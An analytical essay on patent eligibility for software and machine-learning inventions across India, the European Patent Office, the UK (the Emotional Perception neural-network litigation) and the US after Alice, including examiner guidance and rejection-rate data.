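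To keep lawyers from passing its entry test just by mentioning a computer, a patent office could make the hardware requirement hard to meet, as India did. India's patent statute excludes a computer program "per se", and in February 2016 its patent office issued guidelines under which a contribution that lay in a program was eligible only if the applicant claimed the program together with novel hardware. Nearly all software runs on ordinary computers, so the requirement also excluded programs that were inventive by any standard. A conventional computer running *Vicom*'s image processing would have failed it. The office dropped the requirement in revised guidelines in June 2017 and did not restore it in those of July 2025, under which examiners look at the substance of a claim and its technical effect.

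### The Comvik method

The EPO could use an easy entry test because its boards had been developing a stricter test of inventive step at the same time. The main decision is *T 0641/00 (Two identities/COMVIK)* (2002). Comvik's patent covered a SIM card with two identities, which let someone charge work and private calls on one phone to separate accounts. Two competitors had persuaded the EPO to revoke the patent, and Comvik appealed.

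European examiners normally treat an invention as the solution to a technical problem, and they must state the problem without hinting at the solution. The *Comvik* board made an exception for non-technical aims. Splitting the cost of calls is a financial idea, so the board included it in the problem as a requirement given to a telephone engineer. The engineer's task was to make the network distinguish the two kinds of call. A 1990 conference paper already described cards that could hold several applications. An engineer who had read it would have found it obvious to put two identities on one card, so Comvik lost. The board rejected Comvik's argument that the inventor deserved credit for noticing the billing problem, because under this method a non-technical idea earns no credit even if it is new.

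Hitachi's auction shows how the method works. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. An existing online system displayed the falling price to bidders, and the first to press a button won. Network delays could affect who came first, so the system used time information in the messages to put the button presses in order. Another known system synchronised the clocks on the bidders' screens.

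Bidders in Hitachi's auction didn't have to follow it live, because each sent in two prices beforehand, a desired price and a maximum price to use in a tie. Suppose Anna's prices are 80 and 95, Ben's are 80 and 90, and Carl's are 70 and 100. The server lowers the price from 100 to 80, where Anna and Ben tie. It then raises the price by 5 at a time until Ben drops out at 95, and Anna wins. Carl has the highest maximum price, but he loses because his desired price is too low to put him in the tie.

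The board's reasoning goes like this:

1. Check for technical means. The claim names a server, client computers and a network, so it is eligible.
2. Pick the closest existing technology, here the online auction with the button.
3. Sort the features of the claim. Three steps send, receive and store information about the product and the bids. They are technical, but the existing system already did these things. The other nine set the price and find the winner, and (with one possible exception) they are auction rules.
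4. State the technical problem, with the auction rules as part of it. The problem is then how to program a server to apply these rules.
5. Ask whether a skilled programmer, given the rules, would have found the solution obvious. The board thought so, and Hitachi got no patent.

The possible exception in the third step was raising the price gradually to break a tie. A human auctioneer would just look at the bids and pick the highest maximum, so the gradual increase might reflect the way computers work. The board was willing to assume that it was technical, but considered it routine programming.

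Hitachi's best argument was that its rules kept delay from affecting the auction. If all the bids arrive before the auction starts, a slow connection can't make a bidder lose. Delay was a real technical problem, and Hitachi said it had developed the rules solely to remove it. The board replied that the rules avoided the problem instead of solving it by technical means. An auctioneer could collect the same pairs of prices in writing, apply the same rules without a computer and get the same winner. Unlike the earlier systems, which dealt with delay by changing how the machines communicated, Hitachi's used a different kind of auction.

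Hitachi's argument is understandable, since engineers often remove a problem by changing the task. But almost any business decision affects a computer somewhere. If a bank closes all accounts containing less than ten euros, its database becomes smaller and faster. If that counted as a technical solution, so would most of what banks do. Asking whether the scheme would work equally well on paper is a sensible way to exclude such decisions.

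The boards don't always seem to ask that question. A review of 2020 decisions, published on the legal website Mondaq, describes an application from Rakuten about rewards for clicking on an advertisement. Instead of splitting each reward among several users, the system assigned each user a part of the picture and gave the whole reward to the user whose part somebody clicked on. A shopkeeper could run the same scheme with a poster and a pin, but the board found an inventive step. It held that a business person would not have come up with the scheme, because it takes some knowledge of how web pages handle images.

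### Simulated crowds

In *G 0001/19* (2021), the European Patent Office's Enlarged Board had to decide how the *Comvik* method applies when a computer's only output is information about something technical. The patent application described a simulation of a crowd of pedestrians moving through a building, with formulas for each person's frustration and inconvenience, so that an architect could test a design before construction.

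The Enlarged Board held that a simulation can contribute to an inventive step, but not merely because it simulates something technical, since the simulated system is not part of the simulation. The simulation must have an effect beyond running on a computer. That effect can come from measuring something physical at the start, controlling something physical at the end, or adapting the way the computer itself works. Numerical results that could later be used for a technical purpose count only if the claim at least implies that use.

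Supporters of simulation patents argued that a good simulation saves the cost of building prototypes. The Enlarged Board answered that whether to build a prototype is a business decision made by people. By the supporters' logic, a weather forecast would save fuel because some people cancel a drive when they expect rain. The Board's answer is less convincing for simulations than for forecasts, since engineers run simulations to design things. But the numbers in the crowd case could also be used for other purposes, and the claim would have covered those uses too.

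The applicant went back with eleven alternative sets of claims, trying several ways to make the invention technical. The board refused them all in November 2021, according to Mondaq's *end of the corridor for pedestrian simulation*. A later board applied the same reasoning to computer-implemented methods other than simulations, according to *Further effects of programs for computers and G 1/19* in the European Patent Office's digest of its case law.

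### What counts as technical

Almost everything now depends on which features count as technical. In G 1/19 the Enlarged Board deliberately left the term undefined, partly to allow for future developments. In G 3/08 it had conceded that people can honestly disagree about whether programming always involves technical considerations, depending on their "intuitive notion" of the term. It responded by requiring "further technical considerations" beyond those needed to find an algorithm to carry out some procedure, which leaves examiners to look for additional technical considerations without a definition of "technical".

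Applicants have noticed that certain words make an invention seem technical. Boards generally treat measurements as technical, and in a 2024 case about predicting blood glucose, the board complained that applicants use "measurement" liberally to give their inventions "the veneer of technicality". *Review Of EPO Software Decisions In 2024* (Leeming, 2025) also describes a Swiss Re insurance application with "risk exposure components" and "measurement systems". The components were insured people, and the measurement systems could be hospitals sending patient data to the insurer. The board ignored the labels and refused to treat these features as technical.

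Plain relabelling therefore often fails, but choosing a purpose for the claim can work better. In the glucose case, the board considered a method of "analysing glucose monitoring data" and held that further calculation on blood readings was a mental or mathematical exercise. Another board accepted a calculation that multiplied two measurements and compared the result with standard values, in a claim to a method "for estimating glomerular filtration rate", a measure of kidney function. Leeming suggests that the clearer purpose may explain the different result, though the boards may simply have disagreed. The glucose board called an example of automated diagnosis in the office's examination guidelines "clearly erroneous", but the office kept it in the 2025 edition. An applicant in this field can therefore satisfy an examiner with a claim that some boards would reject.

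Limiting a machine learning claim to one purpose gives up a lot of protection, because a good training method is useful for many things. Bosch had a method that added some randomness to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It said that the method had improved anti-lock brakes, but it claimed "a machine learning system" with no particular use. The board wanted evidence of a technical effect across everything the claim covered. It relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no optimisation algorithm beats another across all possible problems. The theorem gives equal weight to many problems that nobody will need to solve, so Bosch's method could still have been better in practice. But Bosch claimed all uses, and a claim limited to brakes would at least have avoided that objection.

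Huawei failed for similar reasons with a way of training a model across several computers. Google failed with an architecture that combined two kinds of model, because the board saw nothing in it beyond mathematics and programming. Two other applicants persuaded the boards to count their mathematics as technical. Dassault Systèmes had adapted its method to graphics processors, which are good at simple repetitive tasks. Hitachi Energy used temperature and vibration readings to predict when the insulation in an electrical transformer would fail. The board observed that the prediction's potential use was not purely technical, since an insurer might use it to set premiums, but accepted the prediction as an indirect measurement of the transformer's condition. The boards still rely on the same ruling, *G 0001/19 (Pedestrian simulation)* (2021), and the office's page for it lists a decision in appeal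 T 942/25 among those that cite it.

The EPO's move therefore shifted the drafting contest to inventive step, where applicants usually have to narrow their claims to succeed. Adding the word "computer" doesn't narrow a claim in practice, since every rival uses one too, but adding a step that makes a simulation technical usually does. In earlier cases, one applicant added a step that controlled a real nuclear reactor, and another a step that acted on real steel, much as Diehr and Lutton's claim ended with the opening of a press. A company that sells simulation software and runs no reactor would have a good argument that it doesn't infringe a claim with the reactor step. Applicants for machine-learning patents face the same choice between a narrow claim that an examiner may allow and a broad one that the boards will probably refuse.

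Appeal results are consistent with this. The boards for electronics and software published 339 decisions in 2019 and 247 in 2020, and the review on Mondaq describes the rates of refusal and revocation as high. The rates vary by board, and the one that mostly sees computer systems adapted to specific purposes seemed significantly less likely to reject applications than the others. Business methods go to a different board. Leeming found no significant shift in the high rejection rates by 2024, though they should have fallen if applicants had found a formula that always worked. The results can't prove this, because most of these appeals come from applicants whom an examiner has already refused. A lawyer who has found the right words gets the patent from the examiner and has no reason to appeal.

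## The United Kingdom: is a neural network a computer program?

The UK's Patents Act 1977 repeats the European list of exclusions, including the words "as such", but for almost twenty years British judges applied it with a different test from the EPO's. They looked at what the inventor had added to existing knowledge, so mentioning a computer did not help an application. Then a company called Emotional Perception AI applied to patent a system built around a neural network, and officials and judges using the same test disagreed about whether the network was a computer program.

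### A network trained to recommend songs

Emotional Perception filed its application in April 2019. Its system takes a song (or a video or text) that somebody likes and recommends another that should produce a similar emotional response.

Training uses pairs of songs. Suppose people describe one song as wistful and another as furious, and software that compares the descriptions puts them 8 units apart in meaning. The network calculates a position for each song from measurable properties such as tempo and loudness, without receiving the descriptions. At first the two positions may be only 3 units apart. The training program then adjusts the network's weights and biases, which are its internal numbers, to bring the distance closer to 8, and does the same for many other pairs. Eventually the network can place a song that nobody has described. According to CMS's *Emotional perception reaches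 the top*, engineers can build the system in hardware or emulate it in software.

The UK Intellectual Property Office's practice notice *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026) points out that the claims mentioned a database of files, a communications network and a user's device as well as the neural network. This ordinary equipment eventually got the claims past the eligibility stage.

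### The Aerotel test and three rulings

The Court of Appeal set out its test in *Aerotel* in 2006. Slaughter and May's *The IP Brief* (2026) lists the four steps:

1. Construe the claim, which means working out what it covers.
2. Identify the actual contribution, or what the inventor has added to human knowledge.
3. Ask whether the contribution falls solely within the excluded subject matter.
4. Check whether the contribution is technical.

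The judgment covered two disputes. Aerotel's patent was for a telephone system for prepaid calls that needed a new kind of exchange. The contribution included a new arrangement of equipment, so the exclusions did not apply. Neal Macrossan had used ordinary computers to automate the paperwork for setting up a company. The court treated that contribution as a business method and a program, so he got no patent.

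In June 2022, a UKIPO hearing officer refused Emotional Perception's application under this test. He first dropped an objection that the invention was only mathematics, because the company had applied the network to a specific task, recommending files. But he held, as the patent attorney firm Keltie explains, that the contribution fell solely within the program exclusion. He found no technical effect beyond the running of a program.

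In the High Court in November 2023, Sir Anthony Mann reversed the decision. He held that the trained network wasn't a computer program, so the exclusion didn't apply. People had written the training software, but the network itself ran on weights learned from examples. He added that even if it were a program, selecting a suitable file and sending it to a user would be a technical effect outside the computer. The office then advised examiners not to object to neural networks under the program exclusion.

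That advice lasted about eight months, until the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in July 2024. Mathys & Squire's *Emotional Perception High Court ruling overturned by Court of Appeal* (2024) reports that the court defined a computer as "a machine which processes information" and a program as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something". On those definitions the network was a computer, whether in hardware or software, and its weights were a program. The judges also disagreed with Mann about the technical effect. A file was worth recommending because of how people felt about it, which the judges considered a matter of aesthetics.

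### Are trained weights a program?

A network consists of many small calculations called neurons. A neuron with two inputs calculates

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs, *w*₁ and *w*₂ the weights, *b* the bias and *f* a fixed function. Suppose *f* keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a song has a tempo score of 0.5 and a loudness score of 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and the bias is 0.1, the neuron gives 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. If training changes the first weight to −0.8, the sum becomes −0.4 and the output is zero. Changing a weight therefore changes what the machine does with the same song, much as editing a line of code would.

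There are reasonable arguments that this still isn't programming. Nobody writes the weights, and an engineer who reads them usually can't predict what the network will recommend. The weights don't form a list of steps such as "if the tempo is above 120, then choose a dance track". An engineer can also fix the weights permanently in a chip's circuits, which leaves no separate software to load.

The UK Supreme Court rejected all of these arguments in February 2026. It defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. As UKIPO summarises the judgment, those instructions include a network's weights and biases, the arrangement of its neurons and the function each neuron applies. They needn't take the form "if X then Y", because computers can also work in parallel. The instructions must determine the result, even if nobody can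 foresee it. The court also held that either a person or a computer can produce the instructions.

Its position on authorship is convincing. Programmers already use compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions that no person wrote. A defender of Mann's view could reply that a compiler only translates a human plan, whereas weights depend on the training data. But a person still chose the data and the goal, and the machine follows the resulting weights as strictly as it follows compiled instructions.

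The court's treatment of hardware is harder to reconcile with ordinary language. It held that a network is an abstract set of instructions even when a manufacturer has fixed the weights in a chip, and that the chip is the computer that runs those instructions. People don't usually say that a machine has a program if nobody can change what it does. But if a fixed chip had no program and a software copy did, the law would treat the same calculation differently depending on how an engineer built it, which the US patent office had tried to avoid in 1996.

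After broadening the meaning of "program", the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "computer". It thought the Court of Appeal's definition would cover ovens, smoke detectors and old-fashioned jukeboxes, which process information in some sense but don't perform computations. Its own definition still included analogue and quantum computers, because it didn't want the law to depend on which technology was common. The two courts were interpreting the same statutory wording, but the Court of Appeal called the network a computer, while the Supreme Court called it a program and the machine running it a computer.

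When negotiators wrote the European list in 1973, a typical program was a series of steps that a person had written for a machine that could also run other programs. A trained network can have some of these features without the others, and the word "program" doesn't specify which ones matter. Mann gave most weight to who had produced the instructions, while the Supreme Court gave most weight to what the instructions do.

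Mann's approach would have been easy to exploit. Suppose a company can't patent its hand-written van planner because of the program exclusion. It could train a neural network on thousands of routes the planner had chosen, until the network usually chose the same ones. The exclusion would no longer apply, although the drivers would notice hardly any difference. This would be redesign, because the company would have changed the product, but not in a way that matters to patent policy. The Supreme Court's definition covers both versions.

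### The intermediate step

Calling the network a program didn't defeat the claims, because the Supreme Court also replaced *Aerotel* with the EPO's any-hardware approach, and the network needs hardware to run. The court called this test a "very low hurdle".

An examiner must now filter the claim's features before assessing novelty and inventive step, keeping only those that contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole. The court called this the intermediate step, a term it took from the Enlarged Board, and it works much like the EPO's *Comvik* method. The filter can remove a feature that looks technical and keep one that looks abstract. If a claim to the van planner included a satellite receiver but never used the van's position, the receiver would contribute nothing. A formula that corrected errors in the receiver's signal would probably contribute, even though it is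 mathematics.

The court didn't apply this filter to Emotional Perception's claims or define it further, because the parties had argued the case under *Aerotel* and no British court had used the filter before. It sent the application back to the UKIPO and kept the existing British test of inventive step, *Pozzoli*. Under that test, an examiner identifies the skilled person and what that person knows, then the inventive concept, then how it differs from earlier work, and finally asks whether the differences were obvious.

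The office published its practice notice on 14 July. Examiners should now object to eligibility "if, and only if" a claim involves no technical means, and they should reconsider any earlier *Aerotel* objection when the applicant responds to it. They may consult the EPO's guidelines on what counts as technical but aren't bound by them. Three days later, the patent attorneys at Reddie & Grose published *Drafting Strategies for UKIPO and EPO Computer-Implemented Inventions After Emotional Perception* (2026).

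The notice doesn't say whether examiners should apply the filter before or after comparing the claim with earlier work. CMS's *UK patent practice note about search and examination* notes that an examiner can apply it afterwards only if somebody has already searched for that work. The notice tells examiners to make sure their search covers the features that contribute, so an examiner who filters too early and wrongly discards a feature may never look for earlier versions of it.

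One of the first detailed decisions under the new test, described in Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026), concerned an on-screen wind gauge for boats made by the sensor company FLIR. A conventional wind gauge shows all 360 degrees, although a sailor usually needs only the part near the current reading. FLIR's gauge shows that part and moves to another when the wind crosses a threshold. A short delay stops the picture from flickering when the wind hovers near the threshold.

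The examiner filtered out almost everything about the gauge as presentation of information, leaving little more than a computer updating a navigation display from sensor readings. The hearing officer restored most of the features because they linked real measurements to the operation of the display. The officer counted the delay because flicker could distract the person steering, relying on an EPO decision about a device that hid advertisements near road junctions to avoid distracting drivers.

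Only three features remained excluded. One was the sliding movement between views, which the hearing officer considered merely a "visually appealing transition". The other two concerned the centre of the dial. Lewis Silkin advises applicants to mention any function beyond appearance when they draft the application. The next applicant with a sliding gauge can therefore write, perhaps truthfully, that the movement helps sailors keep their bearings, without changing the gauge. FLIR still had no patent after the decision, because the hearing officer sent the question of inventive step back to the examiner. The closest comparison was probably an earlier Garmin wind gauge, and the main difference from it might be the delay.

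### Emotional Perception's second refusal

Emotional Perception did worse. An examiner applied the filter twice, before and after considering earlier work, and rejected the claims both times. GJE's *Emotional Perception* describes the features left after filtering as "fairly banal" and common to many computing devices. The examiner found them all in one earlier document and concluded that anything new in the claims must be non-technical.

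The company had a reasonable argument for keeping more. Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO* suggests that the company's network resembles speech recognition or image analysis, since it works from measurable properties of a signal. At the hearing, the office raised the example of a similar network that replaces a loan officer and works from data such as court judgments against the applicant. The two networks' calculations could be almost identical, so if the music network is technical and the loan network isn't, the difference has to come from the data or the purpose. But people supply the emotional descriptions that the music network learns to match, so its link to physical measurements is only partial.

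A hearing officer refused the application again. The ground this time was lack of inventive step, according to a report linked in Bell's *Emotional Perception* (2026). The hearing officer considered his reasoning consistent with the Supreme Court's, while the company's counsel complained of "archaic thinking" (World IP Review, *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’*, 2 October 2026). The company can appeal.

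### Was Aerotel a worse test?

*Aerotel* had advantages. An examiner could disregard the database and the user's device straight away, because the inventor hadn't contributed them. Bell notes that the office often refused applications before considering novelty or inventive step, which saved work on claims with little chance of success. The test also gave the program exclusion a practical role. Under the new approach, the exclusion will seldom decide a case at the first stage, because almost every software claim can mention hardware.

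The UKIPO also argued that both tests lead to the same result, so there was little reason to disturb almost twenty years of practice. According to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*, the Supreme Court replied that nobody could prove this, and that even if it were true, it wouldn't justify ignoring the Enlarged Board. British courts aren't strictly bound by the board but should follow it unless convinced that it is wrong or outside the range of reasonable disagreement.

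The stronger objection to *Aerotel* is that its second step mixed the question of what counts as an invention with the question of what is new. The EPO had dropped its own contribution approach for the same reason. The test also made the choice of office matter more than it should have, because a company can get a patent covering the UK from either the UKIPO or the EPO, and for almost twenty years the two offices interpreted the same exclusion differently.

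The three conflicting rulings are weaker evidence against *Aerotel* than they appear. Mann and the Court of Appeal disagreed first about the meaning of "program", which the courts would have had to settle under any test based on the treaty. They also disagreed about what was technical, but so did the examiner and the hearing officer in FLIR's case, under the new test. The second refusal of Emotional Perception's application fits the office's prediction that results would stay the same, although one application can't establish that. The new approach gives British examiners many more EPO decisions to compare a claim with, but they still have no definition of "technical".

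## United States since 2014: the abstract-idea test and the office's guidance

US judges also lack a definition of "abstract idea", the central term in their test. In *Alice Corporation Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), its latest ruling on whether software is eligible for a patent, the US Supreme Court said that it "need not labor to delimit the precise contours" of an abstract idea. The Federal Circuit and the patent office have had to decide case by case what counts as one, and they don't always agree.

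### The settlement scheme in Alice

Alice's patents dealt with settlement risk, the chance that one side of a financial exchange pays and the other doesn't. Suppose a firm starts the day with $100 at its bank. A supervising institution copies that balance into a "shadow" record. When the firm agrees to pay $70, the institution allows the deal and lowers the shadow balance to $30. If the firm then tries to pay someone else $50, the institution blocks the payment. At the end of the day, the institution instructs the banks to make the permitted payments, which nobody can cancel.

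Alice claimed the scheme as a method, a computer system and a storage medium carrying a program. CLS Bank, which runs a global network for currency transactions, asked a court to declare the claims invalid. Seven of the ten Federal Circuit judges who heard the appeal rejected the method and medium claims, but the court split five to five on the system claims. Four judges thought the system was eligible because it was hardware with special programming, much as Judge Rich had argued in *Alappat*.

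The Supreme Court unanimously rejected all the claims, using a two-step test from *Mayo v. Prometheus*, its 2012 decision about drug dosages:

1. Decide whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If it isn't, it is eligible.
2. If it is, look at the other elements, separately and together, for an "inventive concept" that makes the claim significantly more than a claim to the idea itself.

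At the first step, Justice Clarence Thomas compared the scheme to the hedging in *Bilski*. Financial firms had long used clearing houses to reduce settlement risk, and he cited an 1896 book that discussed them. At the second step, he found that the computer only kept records, obtained data, adjusted balances and sent instructions, all of which computers already did. A modern clearing house could hardly operate without a computer, so claims limited to computers would still have left Alice's rivals almost no room to use the idea.

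The system claims named hardware, but it was equally ordinary. The court said that if naming such hardware were enough, eligibility would "depend simply on the draftsman's art". The method, machine and medium claims to the simple van planner would therefore probably all fail now.

*Alice* made changing the form of a claim much less useful, but the result still depends heavily on how a judge summarises the claim. A judge could describe a van planner as a way of deciding where to go next, which sounds abstract, or as a way of searching ten-stop rounds with less memory, which doesn't. Thomas acknowledged that every invention rests on an abstract idea at some level, and that the exclusion could "swallow all of patent law" if judges weren't careful. He also noted that Alice's method claims didn't purport to "improve the functioning of the computer itself", which lawyers could read as a hint about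 how to draft future claims.

### Improvements and evidence

In *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), the Federal Circuit approved claims to a database. An ordinary relational database might keep customers in one table and orders in another, and somebody has to design the tables first. Enfish put everything in a single table, with rows that defined its columns. According to its patents, this made searches faster and the database more flexible. The court held that the claims were directed to an improvement in how a computer stores and retrieves data. They therefore passed the first step of the abstract-idea test, even though the database ran on ordinary hardware.

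In *Berkheimer v. HP* (2018), which concerned the second step, the Federal Circuit held that whether a step is "well-understood, routine and conventional" to engineers is a question of fact, so a judge can't decide it without evidence if the parties genuinely dispute it. Berkheimer's system archived documents by splitting them into parts, such as a logo or a paragraph, and could store a repeated part just once. Because Berkheimer had stated in the patent's description that existing systems wasted storage on duplicates, the claims that required less duplication survived for the time being. The broader claims failed.

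Applicants could now try to show that they had improved the computer or that a step was unconventional. Either argument can start with what the applicant writes in the description. That isn't necessarily evasion, since a database that finds records faster is a better database, and *Berkheimer* gives no benefit to an applicant who describes an improvement but leaves it out of the claim. But examiners have no laboratory, so they will often have to take the applicant's word that the improvement exists.

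### How the office instructed its examiners

Six days after *Alice*, the patent office told examiners to apply the two-step test to every type of claim. Until then, examiners had used different tests for processes and products.

In April 2018 the office issued a memo on *Berkheimer*. An examiner who called a step conventional now had to support that with an admission by the applicant, a court decision, a publication, or a formal statement of the examiner's own knowledge, which the applicant could challenge.

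In January 2019, under its director Andrei Iancu, the office issued guidance that went further. It sorted abstract ideas into three groups: mathematical concepts, mental processes, and certain methods of organising human activity, such as commerce. A claim that recited one of these would still pass the first step if it integrated the idea into a "practical application". Examiners were told not to discount an element at this stage for being conventional. That made the office's test more like *Diehr*, where an ordinary rubber press helped the claim, than like the second step of *Alice*. *Sixteen Years of §101* (Crouch, 2026) points out that no Supreme Court precedent required these changes.

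A July 2024 update to the guidance added examples about AI, including one about a neural network that looks for unusual activity on a computer network. A claim that only detected and analysed an anomaly was ineligible, but one that also dropped the malicious data and blocked its source was eligible. Applicants can compare the two to see which steps to add. Those steps narrow the claim, which probably wouldn't cover a rival who sells only a detector.

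### What moved the rejection rate

*Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020), a study by two economists at the patent office, measured how examiners reacted to the first three of these events. It compared 33 technology classes in which courts had ruled on abstract ideas with 382 classes that had no eligibility litigation. If rejections rose more in the first group than in the second after *Alice*, the extra rise was probably due to the ruling. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that rejections in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they largely had in the 17 months before the decision.

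Applicants might also have changed their drafting in response, which would have blurred the result. For each event, the economists therefore used only applications filed beforehand and looked only at the examiner's first decision. This mostly excludes redescription and redesign and isolates how the authority itself moved the boundary, which makes the study unusually useful for understanding boundary drift.

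| Event | Change in the chance of an eligibility rejection |
|---|---|
| *Alice*, June 2014 | up 4.7 percentage points |
| *Berkheimer* memo, April 2018 | down 1.6 points |
| Guidance, January 2019 | down 11.6 points |

Toole and Pairolero found that eligibility rejections rose by an average of 31% over the 18 months after *Alice* and fell by an average of 25% over the year after the 2019 guidance. These are relative changes, so 100 rejections before *Alice* would become 131 and then about 98. On that rough arithmetic, the office had roughly cancelled the effect of a unanimous Supreme Court decision within six years. The 2019 estimate is less certain because the economists had fewer details about each application.

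The study also measured uncertainty, defined as how much rejection rates varied among examiners in the same field. If one examiner rejects 10% of applications on eligibility and a colleague rejects 70%, an applicant's chances depend heavily on who gets the file. Uncertainty in the affected classes rose by 26% after *Alice* and fell by 44% after the 2019 guidance. The *Berkheimer* memo had no distinct effect on it, according to the USPTO's summary of the study. Lower uncertainty doesn't show that examiners' decisions were correct, since examiners would also agree if they all allowed every application.

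Toole and Pairolero also scored how abstract each application's language was. In the affected classes, *Alice* raised the chance of rejection by a further 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in abstractness. Abstract language may simply reflect abstract inventions, but the result gave applicants a reason to use more concrete words.

Crouch's data show the share of rejections that included an eligibility ground from 2010 to early 2026. *Mayo* hardly affected this share in 2012, although it introduced the test that *Alice* later repeated. The share jumped in 2014, when the office pressed examiners to apply the test, and fell sharply in January 2019. In the business-method units, the share rose from 30–40% before *Alice* to about 90%, then fell to about 50%.

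After 2020, the rate of eligibility rejections rose again even though the 2019 guidance stayed in force. Crouch checked whether applicants had started filing in riskier fields, but this didn't explain the rise. He suspects the cause was the change of directors, since Iancu had pushed the rate down and his successors were more supportive of eligibility rejections. If so, the boundary moved without any change in the statute, the leading precedent or the written guidance.

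### Recentive and machine learning

A television network showing American football has to decide which game to broadcast in each city. About 200 regional markets allow more than a million possible arrangements for a single week, according to Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025). Recentive had four patents on using machine learning for this task and for scheduling live events such as concerts. One method trained a model on past events, asked the user what to prioritise, such as revenue or attendance, generated a schedule, and updated it when conditions changed. Recentive sued the broadcaster Fox in 2022.

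The Federal Circuit ruled against Recentive in April 2025. The patents allowed "any suitable machine learning technique", from a decision tree to a neural network, and Recentive had conceded that it wasn't claiming an improvement to machine learning itself. It argued that its models trained repeatedly and adjusted to new data, but the court found both features "incident to the very nature of machine learning". People had previously made event schedules by hand, and the court held that doing an old task faster, or in a new field, doesn't make an abstract idea eligible.

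Recentive replied that progress in AI often consists of adapting known techniques to new data and goals, and that its claims left everyone else free to use machine learning. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reports that Recentive also accused the court of confusing eligibility with novelty and obviousness. Justice Stewart had made the same objection in *Flook*. The objection has some force, because "existing technology in a new field" sounds like a reason to call something obvious. But Recentive's patents disclosed little beyond the suggestion to try machine learning on scheduling, so the public would have learned almost nothing in exchange for granting them.

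The court limited its holding to patents that apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing any improvement to the models. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025).

### The office goes the other way

In August 2025, less than four months after *Recentive*, the office reminded examiners in software fields by memo not to label a step a mental process if no human mind could practically perform it. It also reminded them to reject a claim as ineligible only when it was more likely than not to be ineligible.

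The memo also distinguished claims that recite mathematics from claims that merely involve it. In one of the office's examples, a claim to training a neural network on a set of data doesn't recite mathematics. In another, the claim does recite it, because it names the training algorithms, backpropagation and gradient descent. Engineers commonly train neural networks with those algorithms, so both applicants may be doing the same thing, with the first describing it in less detail. The vaguer claim has an easier start at the office, even though vagueness was a large part of the problem in *Recentive*. A careful lawyer can partly satisfy both the office and the court by keeping the claim general and putting the detail in the description.

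*Ex parte Desjardins* came next, in September. The application concerned a problem in training one model on several tasks, which is that learning a second task tends to erase the first. The inventors' method estimates how important each weight is to the first task and protects the important ones. In a simple version, changing a weight incurs a penalty of

importance × (change)²

Changing a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.5 if its importance is 10, but only 0.025 if its importance is 0.1. Training therefore mostly alters weights that matter little for the first task.

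The office's appeal board had objected to eligibility on its own initiative. The new director, John Squires, then convened a review panel, also on his own initiative, and sat on it. The panel vacated the objection because the method improved how the model itself works. Sterne Kessler's *PTAB Year in Review* explains that the panel also warned against describing AI claims so generally that any machine learning becomes an unpatentable algorithm. The applicants still had no patent, because the board's finding of obviousness stood. On 4 November the decision became precedential, so it binds examiners and the appeal board (Carey, 2025, *Desjardins Decision Made Precedential*).

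In December the USPTO issued memos about eligibility declarations, sworn statements in which an applicant or expert can give evidence that, for example, an invention improves a technology. A day later, it announced changes to the examiners' manual based on *Desjardins*, with more training to follow.

*Desjardins* and *Recentive* don't contradict each other directly. One approved a better way of training models and the other refused a new use for standard models. The conflict is over the claims in between, where an applicant says that adapting a known technique was itself an improvement. These are the likely results for three versions of the van planner:

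| Claim | Patent office | Federal Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Try every order of stops on a computer and pick the quickest | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| Train a standard neural network on past journeys to predict travel times, then pick the quickest order | Uncertain | Ineligible |
| Train the network on a second city while protecting the weights that matter for the first | Eligible | Probably eligible |

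Examiners seem to have changed less than the director's statements suggest. Crouch reports that the appeal board's reversal rate for eligibility rejections rose from about 10% to 29% under Squires, while the examiners' rejection rate fell only slightly. He concludes that examiners respond more to structured guidance and training than to decisions and speeches. That fits what happened in 2019. But his data cover only the first few months under Squires, so the changes to the manual had little time to take effect. The data also leave out applications that an examiner allowed without any rejection, so they could miss part of a shift towards leniency.

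### When the office and the courts disagree

The Federal Circuit doesn't defer to the office on eligibility. In *In re Rudy* (2020), a case about choosing the colour of a fishing hook, the court said the office's guidance isn't the law and can't change it. Applicants can therefore follow the guidance, receive a patent, and have a court invalidate it when they first try to enforce it.

The appeals process makes it hard to correct an office that is too generous. A disappointed applicant can appeal a rejection to the board and then to the Federal Circuit, but an applicant who gets a patent too easily has no reason to complain. Rivals may not care until they receive a letter demanding money. Years can pass before a judge sees the claim, and by then the office may have granted many others like it.

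A patent that would fail in court can still be worth something. Fox won *Recentive* at the earliest stage, on a motion to dismiss, yet the dispute lasted three years from the complaint to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear it. A small company might prefer to pay for a licence rather than fight for that long. But an owner who relies on a weak patent can lose a very large sum. The insurer and bank USAA won verdicts of $222.9 million against PNC Bank over patents on depositing cheques by phone, but lost them when the Federal Circuit held the patents abstract. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes On USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused to review the case in May. Mealey's *High Court Won't Consider Whether Federal Circuit Wrongly Applied Alice Test* (2026) describes another case the Court refused that day, between a patent owner and Lyft. The patent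 office's appeal board had found the owner's claims eligible, but the Federal Circuit reversed the board.

The Federal Circuit's other rulings in 2026 have mostly gone against patent owners:

- In February it held a machine-learning patent asserted against Amazon's Echo devices abstract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Keeps Defense Win in AI Patent Case at Federal Circuit* (2026).
- In July it did the same to patents on machine learning for dental images, as reported in Mealey's' *Dental Machine Learning Patent Abstract, Federal Circuit Agrees With Judge* (2026).
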